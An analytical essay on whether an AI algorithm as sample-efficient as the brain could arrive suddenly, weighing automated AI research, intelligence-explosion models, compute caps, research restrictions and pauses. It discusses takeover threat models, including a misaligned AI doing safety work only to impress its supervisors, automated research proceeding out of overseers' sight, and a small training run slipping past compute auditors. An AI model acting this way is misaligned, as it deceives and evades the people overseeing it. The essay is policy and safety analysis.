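LLMs might transform research before anyone finds a more sample-efficient learner. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel asks whether AI companies need human sample efficiency for their two main goals, automating office work and AI research. He thinks they don't need it for common office tasks. Training a person who had to read every public program on GitHub to become a competent developer would make no sense, because that person could then work on only one project at a time, whereas the cost of training a model can be spread over billions of sessions.

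The arithmetic supports his view. Grok 4's training took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which comes to 5 × 10^17 FLOP per session over a billion sessions. If a person uses 10^24 FLOP to grow up and then works 80,000 hours, each hour of work takes 1.25 × 10^19 FLOP of learning, 25 times as much. The LLM's training therefore uses less compute for the same amount of work if an average session replaces more than 2.4 minutes of human work.

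This reasoning fails for jobs that often involve problems unlike anything in the training data. Patel includes software engineering among these jobs, and says he would bet that demand for human engineers will be higher in 2028 than in mid-2026. He writes that for such jobs, the laboratories plan to automate AI research first and then have the automated researchers solve sample efficiency. He leaves open whether AIs without human sample efficiency could do that.

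In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), Patel expects superintelligence by 2030, and AIs as good as the best human AI researchers within a couple of years or even months. Earlier that year, he would have said superintelligence was most of a decade away. He changed his mind because AI systems had gone in about two years from struggling with high-school math competitions to solving problems that had defeated experts for decades.

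Toby Ord, a philosopher, objected that these systems prove things but show very little sign of asking powerful questions or founding new fields. Patel thinks this matters less in machine learning, where companies want whatever works, with or without a theory, and much of the progress comes from persistence and combining known ideas. His example is the Transformer. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, believes people could have invented it two years earlier, because many already saw attention, its central mechanism, as a way to train in parallel and pass information across long texts.

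A brain-efficient learner may or may not be that kind of invention. Branwen's catapulting recipe combines known ingredients at an untried size, and automated researchers could run the arithmetic test he proposes. Byrnes believes that a basic insight is missing, and he expects LLMs to help find it only in the way that other research tools do, such as Google and PyTorch, a standard programming library for machine learning.

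Patel's *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) addresses a complaint from Cindy Wu, a critic on X, that the hard part of AI research is defining a measure that a system can't game. Patel answers that good measures exist, such as the error on unseen text or how quickly a system masters an unfamiliar video game. Data efficiency is unusually easy to score. The NanoGPT Slowrun already scores it, and an automated researcher could enter thousands of times. But such a researcher might drop any method that scored badly early on, and both Branwen's theory and the idea that some algorithms win only at scale predict that a method that eventually succeeds would score badly at first.

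Patel grants that current models lack basic learning abilities and are worse than people at almost everything. But he expects narrow skill at AI research to be enough, because it could fit the progress from GPT-3 to GPT-6 into a single year and produce systems that learn more like people. This is possible, but it assumes that faster research of the present kind leads to human-like learning, and he says the last few years of progress came mostly from more and better data.

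### Headroom and the software feedback loop

MacAskill and Moorhouse's rough figure, that LLMs learn 100,000 times less efficiently than people, is also an estimate of how far software could improve before it matched the brain. Their paper *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes what could drive that improvement. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total cognitive work of AI systems grows more than 500 times faster. Once the two are of similar size, total research effort would grow at nearly the AI rate.

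Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) puts the headroom at about 10,000. This is ten times lower because Forethought assumes a training run of 10^28 FLOP, instead of 10^29, for the first AI able to automate AI research. If a run of Grok 4's size were enough, the headroom would be only 500.

The feedback loop is the subject of Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*. AI that can do all AI research improves software, the better software makes the AI a better researcher, and the cycle repeats on the same chips. Against this, improvements become harder to find. The outcome depends on r, the number of times software doubles when total research effort doubles. In Forethought's model, each doubling of software takes

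2^(p × (1/r − 1))

times as long as the one before, where p is lower the less researchers gain from working in parallel. With p at 0.5, a value chosen here for illustration, and r at Forethought's median of 1.2, each doubling takes about 6% less time than the last. At r = 0.4, the bottom of Forethought's range, each takes 68% longer and the loop dies away.

The model starts when AI replaces every researcher at a company with 30 equally able copies that think 30 times faster, so research labour rises 900-fold. Software then improves 2 to 32 times faster, with a median of 8. Much of the extra labour is wasted because the chips available for experiments stay the same. Forethought estimates about a 60% chance that more than three years of ordinary AI progress would happen in under a year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years of it would. It calls the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation.

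The table gives a simpler estimate of how soon such researchers might match the brain's compute efficiency, assuming a 10,000-fold gap and a constant pace after the initial speed-up.

| Pace before automation | No speed-up | 2× faster | 8× faster | 32× faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-fold a year (Forethought's assumption for all software) | 3.3 years | 20 months | 5 months | 5 weeks |
| 3-fold a year (MacAskill and Moorhouse, training only) | 8.4 years | 4.2 years | 13 months | 3 months |
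| 1.3-fold a year (Byrnes, core learning algorithm only) | 35 years | 18 years | 4.4 years | 13 months |

The top row includes gains from better data and from tools built around a model, neither of which would make the model learn more from each example. The lower rows are closer to what a brain-efficient learner requires, and using them lengthens Forethought's five months to between one and four and a half years. All the estimates apply only if the existing approach can be improved to the brain's level, which Byrnes denies.

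Forethought leaves paradigm changes out of its model and says that only a paradigm change could make progress 30 times faster over a year. Eth and Davidson look at the history of algorithms in general for hints about how a very different type of AI might improve. Nearly half of the families of algorithms saw essentially no efficiency gains over several decades, about a quarter doubled in efficiency every one to three years, and another quarter doubled in less than a year. So automated researchers could find a new approach very easy or impossible to improve.

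### How much AI research AI was doing in late 2026

The best outside evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, which spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Scores on Anthropic's version of a broad index of benchmarks had grown 1.9 times faster. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that including models from all developers lowers this to 1.4, and that METR guesses AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

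Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that the details could speed up other developers. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the change.

Employees' own estimates are much higher. Users of Anthropic's most capable internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). In May, METR (2026) judged an earlier Anthropic survey weak evidence because of its small sample and the framing of its questions. Still, a twelvefold gain for individuals is compatible with a twofold gain for the company. If AI made 55% of the necessary work 12 times faster and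 left the rest unchanged, the work as a whole would go about twice as fast.

A new learning algorithm would be among the most important contributions to model training, so the type of work AI can do matters more for this scenario than how much it speeds up research overall. METR heard that most of the acceleration came from AI assisting people, with some signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part. Patel cites Anthropic's figure that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. But Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), summarised METR as finding that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

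The sceptics accept that AI is helping. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, calculates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. If his threshold corresponds to r = 1, his estimate of r is 0.1 to 0.2, well below Forethought's lowest value. He wrote before METR published, and he acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. METR's doubling is consistent with his estimate, because a one-time gain from better tools can be large without feeding on itself. However, METR saw no bottleneck likely to stop further acceleration in the next twelve months, although it had changed its mind about bottlenecks several times during the work.

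In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (2026), AI researcher Nathan Lambert agrees that AI will be superhuman at programming large groups of chips within a few years and will make experiments much easier. He doubts that this will make models dramatically different in nature, but he thinks good ideas will matter more once they are easy to carry out. A researcher with an unusual learning algorithm could then test it without a team of engineers, so the discovery would come somewhat sooner even under Lambert's modest forecast.

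Progress so far has also been uneven. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found an acceleration in three of four measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. It found none in the fourth, which is based on WeirdML, a test that allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools. This is consistent with AI improving fastest where it can practise at enormous length. However, WeirdML had only about a year of earlier data, so the analysis could easily have missed an acceleration.

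### If AI finds the algorithm

The compute overhang would be about the same whoever made the discovery, because it depends on the size of the clusters and how much a brain computes. If waiting for automated researchers delayed the discovery by two years, the largest cluster could be ten times bigger by then, which would make the overhang ten times bigger too.

AI would add to the number of researchers. If this sped up progress eightfold, Forethought's median figure, closing a thousandfold gap would take nine months instead of the six years needed at a threefold improvement a year. Extra researchers could not shorten each training run, though. If a run took 73 days, a company could complete only five in succession in a year, however many AIs studied the results. The AI researchers would also occupy chips that could otherwise train or run the new learner.

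People would probably see less of what happened. In *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball expects the automation of research to take place almost entirely out of public view. An AI that ran thousands of small experiments might record the decisive one as another gain in efficiency, and its human supervisors might take weeks to notice that the rate of improvement had changed. The company would already control a large cluster, so it would avoid the delay a start-up would face in finding chips. Rivals would find the algorithm harder to copy than better training data because, as Patel points out, they can extract data from a model's public answers but not the details of how its developer trained it.

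AIs good enough to find the algorithm would already be doing much of the work in AI companies and perhaps elsewhere, so a learner that reached human level would be less novel than it would be today. It would still add the ability to learn a new job from a little experience, which those AIs might lack. Byrnes replies that he isn't sure it matters who makes the discovery, because he considers the period before it the lesser problem and wants to prepare for what follows.

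Whether a person or AI finds the algorithm matters for forecasting. If a person finds it in a toy model, there may be no earlier change in anything measured in LLMs. If AI finds it, the share of research that AI does without help would have to rise first, and an evaluator with METR's access could observe the increase. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) already considers it plausible that Anthropic's models of July 2026 had crossed the company's early-warning threshold, though it agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

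## What the scenario implies for safety work, regulation and pauses

Companies and governments have to choose their safety measures before anyone knows whether a brain-efficient learner is possible. Many of those choices depend on how much computation the first working version would need. If it needed a thousand human lifetimes of computation, only a few companies could train it, and everyone else could watch it improve for a year or more. If it needed only one lifetime, any group with about $4 million could train it, and most current proposals for controlling AI would not cover that group.

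### Preparing before the algorithm looks important

Byrnes works on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. In *Foom & Doom 1* he argues that researchers must solve it while brain-like AI can still do little more than toy demonstrations. They should also have protocols by then for testing a dangerous system on an isolated computer, because he expects superintelligence to follow within two years. At 100 times human speed a training run takes 73 days, so two years leave room for ten generations, and researchers could learn something from each about the next. At the short end of his range, a single training run produces superintelligence, so there is no earlier generation to study.

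He also doubts that weaker AI could do the safety research for us. An AI that doesn't share our goals has no reason to solve alignment properly. At best it would try to impress its supervisors, and wrong ideas about alignment have often impressed people. That worry applies to any kind of AI, but Byrnes also thinks that once a brain-like AI is good enough to help with alignment, it will find it much easier to invent superintelligence than to solve alignment. Superintelligence would take a little more adjustment to a design that nearly works, while alignment takes new concepts and the ability to foresee problems that nobody has met. A laboratory could set its AI to work only on alignment, but it would have to hope that every rival with the same algorithm did the same.

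Joe Carlsmith has proposed using AI to make AI development safer, forecast its risks and restrain it where necessary. Byrnes replies that these plans fail whether or not the algorithm stays secret. If it gets out, so many groups will use it that nobody will have time for the plans. If it stays secret, outsiders can't assess the risk, do alignment research on the system or strengthen society's defences against it. Tests would also be less informative than they are for LLMs, because a system that keeps learning might fail a test one week and pass it the next.

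There is more reason for hope if, as Greenblatt forecasts, an early version is wasteful and runs on a large cluster. Safety researchers could experiment on that version and use it in their work while only a few companies could afford to train one. If developers combined it with LLMs, as he thinks they might, some of their current methods for supervising LLMs would probably still work.

Christiano has suggested that well-behaved early AI systems could also take up the opportunities that a hostile one would need to grow explosively, such as unexploited ways of making money or poorly secured chips. Byrnes answers that this works only if each generation is a small step up from the last. Even after mediocre human-level AIs had spread round the world for five years, he says, a much more capable system could outbid or overpower them all, because it would see opportunities they had missed. He thinks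 the same would hold if the transition came in three or five stages, since at least one would be a large enough leap. He gives little argument for this. If an algorithm took years to go from needing a thousand lifetimes of experience to needing one, and companies deployed each improvement, there might be no single leap of that size.

A developer could also slow down on purpose. Byrnes thinks this would take excellent secrecy and a lead large enough for cautious, step-by-step testing, and that it would add months at best. If a training run takes 73 days, a six-month lead leaves time for two.

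Preparing early would waste fairly little effort if the gradualists are right, while waiting could do great harm if Byrnes is right, but it is hard to know what to prepare. Some of the work doesn't depend on the algorithm, including isolated test environments, protection against theft of a model's parameters, and rules about who may decide to continue a run. The choice of alignment methods does depend on it. Byrnes studies the brain because he expects the new AI to resemble it, but if the discovery is a very large LLM trained by Branwen's catapulting recipe, methods developed for LLMs would probably be a better starting point. One commenter on Byrnes's post inferred that aligning LLMs achieves little if they can neither reach human level nor speed up safety research. That conclusion holds only if both conditions do, and Greenblatt disputes at least the idea that the new approach would leave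 LLMs behind.

### Caps on training computation

Governments that wanted to restrain AI would probably start with computation, because large clusters are easy to find. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes a scheme in which governments would prohibit training runs above a set number of FLOP, move all but the smallest clusters into monitored data centres, and track chip production so that new chips went only there. They would also inspect one another. People could keep using existing models. The scheme works only if dangerous models need large clusters and models trained below the cap are harmless.

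A brain-efficient learner would break both. According to Forethought, the proposed international agreement that Barnett builds on recommends a cap of 10^24 FLOP. That is 1/500 of the compute used to train Grok 4, so the cap would stop every leading LLM. But it is also the central estimate of the computation in a human lifetime. The table shows how many H100s it would take to finish a run within a year at 35% of their peak speed.

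| Training computation (FLOP) | What it corresponds to | H100s for a one-year run | Position relative to the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | Ten H100s for two weeks, as Byrnes expects | 1 | 100 times below |
| 10^23 | A lifetime at Byrnes's brain speed | 9 | 10 times below |
| 10^24 | Central lifetime anchor | 90 | At the cap |
| 10^27 | Greenblatt's wasteful first version | 90,000 | 1,000 times above |

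Lowering the cap would not help much. A cap of 10^21 FLOP, a tenth of Byrnes's figure, would forbid a researcher from running a single H100 on one project for more than about a month. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls between 3-fold and 60-fold a year, which forces governments to keep lowering the cap and to monitor ever smaller clusters. He thinks governing AI through computation would probably become infeasible if one consumer GPU were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. He is more tentative about a dramatically more efficient new kind of AI, but he classes its arrival as almost impossible to reverse. Byrnes had the RTX 4090 in mind, and he reported in January 2023 that about 130,000 had already been sold, apparently mostly to individuals with gaming PCs.

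Monitoring large clusters would still limit how many copies anyone could run. At the central estimate of the brain's speed, a group with 90 hidden H100s could run about 30 copies of its finished learner at human speed, against 390,000 on Colossus 2. That limit would constrain a group that wants to outcompete everyone else much more than one that wants to do damage. Even a government that had deleted every copy of a dangerous model might be unable to prove it. Barnett points out that training already spreads many copies of a model's parameters over many chips, and that the parameters of the largest open models take up only about a terabyte.

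If a cap forbade inefficient runs on huge clusters, developers could improve the algorithm only in small experiments. The first version to reach human level would then be efficient enough to fit under the limit, and anyone with 90 H100s could copy it. The cap would have delayed human-level AI by years, perhaps many, but it would also have removed the early, compute-intensive stage that gradualists rely on for warning.

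The length of the delay would depend on the kind of algorithm people were looking for. Forethought notes that between 2017 and 2025 better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given LLM performance about 21,400-fold at the scales companies actually used, but would have cut it only about 155-fold if runs had stayed at 10^18 FLOP. Most of the gain came from algorithms that help mainly at large scale. A hard cap on the size of runs would therefore slow algorithmic progress as well, and governments would have less need to restrict research. Forethought expects the opposite effect from AI 2040, a plan that would let training runs grow from 10^26 to 10^32 FLOP by 2035 while holding algorithms back, because larger runs would make good algorithms harder to miss. A cap at 10^24 FLOP would thus work quite well against a successor to the Transformer that is better only at great scale, but badly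 against the learner Byrnes expects, which should show its advantage on ten chips.

### Whether the largest companies would get there first

If the biggest developers always discovered dangerous capabilities first, governments might have time to react even if a cap eventually failed. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, argue that these developers usually will. They describe two effects of cheaper and more efficient training. The access effect lets more people reach a given level of performance. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect lets everyone get more from the same budget, so the companies with the largest budgets stay ahead and discover new capabilities first, while older capabilities spread to smaller groups.

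It follows that governments can deal with the worst risks, at least for a time, by overseeing a few large developers. The developers would test their models, warn the authorities about what was coming, and build defences with their stronger systems before weaker ones spread. Pilz and colleagues say that the value of all this depends on the time between a large company's discovery and the capability's spread to malicious or careless people. If efficiency improves at a steady rate, that time is

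lag = log(leader's computation / follower's computation) / log(efficiency gain per year).

A follower with a hundredth of the leader's computation is about 4.2 years behind if efficiency improves threefold a year, and 1.1 years behind if it improves sixtyfold.

A sudden discovery removes the lag, the period in which only the leader has a capability and can prepare others for it. Suppose a capability takes 10^27 FLOP, the leader can afford 10^26 and the follower 10^24, and a new algorithm cuts the requirement to 10^24. Both can train the same model as soon as they have the algorithm. The leader can still train a more capable one, because it can afford a hundred times as much computation, so the performance effect remains.

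The argument also assumes at first that everyone gets each improvement in efficiency at the same time. Pilz and colleagues later relax this assumption, and think that large companies often find improvements first because they attract top researchers and have stopped publishing details. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes gives a reason to doubt that this holds for a new kind of algorithm. People do far more tinkering on small clusters than on huge ones, so a start-up or a university group could easily find the algorithm. That group might first reach human level with the chips it had, because adapting the program to the world's largest cluster would take extra work and require persuading someone to pay for it.

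His main objection is that an AI's ability to make a pandemic pathogen or wreck an ecosystem depends on its absolute capabilities, even if another AI is ahead of it. He thinks one or a few systems as inventive as the mathematician John von Neumann could probably cause a pandemic. The stronger AI would help only if its owners used it to protect everyone else, and they might fail to coordinate, find attack much easier than defence, or not try. He compares this to gain-of-function research, in which scientists make pathogens more dangerous in order to study them. The world's many clever people and powerful institutions have not banned it.

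The two positions are closer than they look. Pilz and colleagues say that some uses of AI may favour the attacker, with biotechnology as their main example, and that governments should prepare early to restrict such capabilities. They also note that where performance reaches a ceiling, the leaders' advantage shrinks and smaller groups catch up. They disagree with Byrnes about how often the leaders' advantage protects other people. It probably does in cybersecurity, where a better model can find and fix weaknesses before a worse one exploits them, but Byrnes has the stronger case on engineered diseases.

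### Restricting the research itself

If governments can't control the chips, they could try to restrict AI research. Barnett thinks they would need some research restrictions to restrain AI for more than a few months, ideally covering only work that increases general capabilities. He suggests that governments could keep track of researchers and interview them regularly about their work. It helps that few people can advance the leading models, so a country would have trouble recruiting them into a secret programme unnoticed. But researchers could move to a country that refused to cooperate, and a government that won't let inspectors into its military data centres probably won't show them its classified research either. Rules aimed at human researchers would also be much less useful if AI systems could do the research themselves.

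The small number of experts is less reassuring in this scenario than it is for LLMs. Governments can list the people who know how to train a model on 100,000 chips, but nobody knows who might discover how the cortex learns. A serious list of candidates would include neuroscientists, mathematicians and hobbyists. A rule broad enough to cover the discovery would also cover much ordinary brain research.

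Byrnes considers such rules so unlikely that discussing them is a waste of time, even if they would be desirable. He finds it hard to imagine a government treating papers about toy models like nuclear secrets. He notes that when the United States restricted the export of an algorithm, it spread anyway and the restrictions were struck down as unconstitutional. The proposed agreement that sets the 10^24 cap does call for limits on research, though it describes such a ban as "controversial and normally a bad idea".

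Dangerous research is also hard to tell apart from useful research. Byrnes says that almost everyone he can think of who is trying to replace LLMs with something more powerful describes the work in terms that sound like safety, such as controllability, robustness or interpretability. He thinks most of them are sincere. A regulator who sorted projects by their stated purpose would approve many of these projects. Public campaigns against LLMs may even help these researchers, who can claim to be on the campaigners' side.

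He calls the remaining measures slightly helpful. Governments could announce that companies may cooperate on safety without breaking competition law, and perhaps change the rules on liability. Barnett would add compulsory reporting of capabilities and protection for whistleblowers. These could reveal a discovery made inside a large company but would probably miss one made by four people in a rented office.

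### Pauses and the hardware that piles up

The overhang argument against pausing AI is that chips would keep improving during a pause, so progress would catch up quickly once training resumed. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* explains that safety researchers would then have less time to work with each generation of models, and society would have less time to adapt to it. If we knew this would happen, it might be better not to pause and to hope that computing power kept progress smooth.

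A brain-efficient learner strengthens the overhang argument, because it could use the accumulated chips without years of further scaling. The argument's strength also depends on how much computing power would accumulate during a pause. A commenter on *Against "argument from overhang risk"* calculates that after a three-year pause a billion dollars would buy 64 times as much computation, and that better algorithms would multiply that by another 64, for a total of 4,096. The first factor is too high for a fixed budget. Pilz and colleagues report that GPU performance per dollar doubled about every two years, which gives a factor of 2.8 over three years. The largest single cluster is growing much faster, at a rate of roughly 35-fold in three years, but only because companies keep spending more on it.

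The table applies that 35-fold growth to the number of learners that the largest cluster could train in 90 days.

| Lifetimes of computation the first version needs | Learners today, or after a pause that also freezes the number of chips | Learners after a three-year pause in which clusters keep growing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 | 100,000 |
| 10 | 300 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 100 |

Byrnes thinks the argument "would carry very little weight", since he estimates that the overhang already exists. The top row partly supports him, since 3,000 lifetimes is already enough for an abrupt jump. But if the first version is wasteful, as in the bottom row, today's largest cluster can barely train it, and three more years of construction would provide comfortably more computation than it needs. So his reply holds only if he is also right that the learner needs little computation. Even in the top row,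 an owner with 35 times more chips could run 35 times more copies on the first day.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares answer a bolder version of the argument on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, their book on the danger of superintelligence. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?* addresses the claim that developers should advance as fast as possible, so that the smartest AIs always use most of the world's computing power and no single breakthrough can unleash thousands of them. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that intelligence probably has thresholds. An AI that needed a large share of the world's chips might be clever enough to invent algorithms and chip designs that soon allowed a thousand smarter ones. In that case, using all the hardware at one moment doesn't prevent an overhang at the next. They add that if training is what requires so many chips,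 those chips become free to run copies as soon as it ends.

They also reject the idea that a steady supply of smarter AIs would teach people to build safe ones. Developers grow AI systems through training instead of designing them piece by piece, and in their view nobody is close to knowing how to grow one that reliably cares about what its designers want. Practicing as early as possible doesn't supply that knowledge. For anyone who shares Greenblatt's view, this is their weakest reply, because experiments on early versions could supply some of it. Finally, they point out that Altman used the overhang argument to justify moving fast and then set about building far more computing hardware. That is inconsistent, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong.

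Other replies concern what happens when a pause ends. *Against "argument from overhang risk"* argues that a pause clearly gains time if superintelligence would otherwise have arrived before the pause ended. It adds that capabilities would probably not catch up fully afterwards, since progress needs more than hardware. AI Impacts leaves the size of the catch-up open, with possibilities ranging from full recovery to a return to the old rate of progress without making up the lost ground. The outcome also depends on whether governments lift the limits gradually or a developer evades them all at once.

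History offers little guidance, since AI Impacts found no clear case of overhang in other technologies. In the discussion of *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, however, commenters raised navies between the world wars. Total tonnage figures seem to show a lag and a rapid catch-up for the United States, and perhaps for Italy, but not for the other great powers. One commenter used the case to describe how a pause on AI might fail. Each country would find its own way round the rules until one gained a threatening advantage, and the others would then have to abandon the pause in a hurry. Another commenter, on the AI Impacts blog, objected to comparing AI with other technologies, arguing that most are limited by research into the technology itself, while AI may be limited by computing power, which gets cheaper whether or not anyone pauses.

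The effect of a pause depends on whether it also stops the growth of computing power. If it stops both that growth and large training runs, safety researchers get more time without a larger jump later, and the overhang argument fails. If it stops only the training runs, the surplus of computing power grows in the meantime, so the pause is worthwhile only if researchers use the time well. Barnett's scheme falls between the two. It would let chip production continue, so the surplus would keep growing, but in monitored data centres where governments could decide who used it. None of these versions would stop someone experimenting with a toy model from finding the algorithm during the pause.

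### The pacing debate of late 2026

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei called on the industry to slow capability gains, and Altman and Musk endorsed the idea within hours, according to PYMNTS's *Experts Say Potential Frontier AI Slowdown Won't Slow Adoption* (2026). The National's *An AI slowdown could be exactly what businesses need* (2026) describes the aim as giving safety research and independent evaluation time to catch up. A company could follow this proposal and still keep installing chips, because the proposal concerns how fast models improve.

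In this debate, "overhang" can also mean a surplus created by better models rather than extra chips. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, suggests that pacing may be sincere but would also suit the leading laboratories by giving them time to reduce "overhangs caused by model advancement". The National describes a similar surplus of unused abilities. In one survey, 88% of organisations used AI in at least one part of their business, but the use of AI agents stayed in single digits in almost every part. A pause could shrink this surplus while the surplus of computing power grew.

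A pause might also slow the construction of data centres. *Are we slowing down AI progress?*, from the investment manager Invesco, treats improving models as one of the two main sources of demand for computing power, so a real slowdown would threaten the building boom. Invesco expected the effect to be short-lived and doubted that the laboratories were serious. By November the market had turned for other reasons. MacCarthy and Klaus (2026), in *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers*, blame that month's crash, which wiped out some $3 trillion in value, on doubts that revenue would ever justify the spending. They cite an estimate by the research firm Gartner that the industry will spend $7 trillion on infrastructure through 2030 and earn $3.6 trillion from it. If the largest cluster took 14 months to double instead of seven, it would grow about sixfold in three years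 instead of 35-fold, and a pause would add less to the overhang.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes leaving AI companies' chips in place but moving much of their computing power from capabilities research to customers and safety work. Companies would disclose how they divide their computing power, and independent auditors would check the figures. In the paper's illustration, capabilities research drops from 64% of a company's computing power to 19%, and the share that serves customers rises from 19% to 51%. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap on capabilities research from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. They think this is probably too little on its own, so governments should use the year to set up something more durable.

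Such a cap could work against LLM research, which uses enormous amounts of computation, but it would hardly affect a learner as efficient as the brain. In 90 days, 15% of Colossus 2 could perform about 450 lifetimes of computation. A single lifetime would use 0.03% of the cluster's work over that period, and an auditor who checked only the broad shares would be unlikely to notice it. If the run succeeded, the company could move the other 85% back within days, unless the auditors had the power to stop it.
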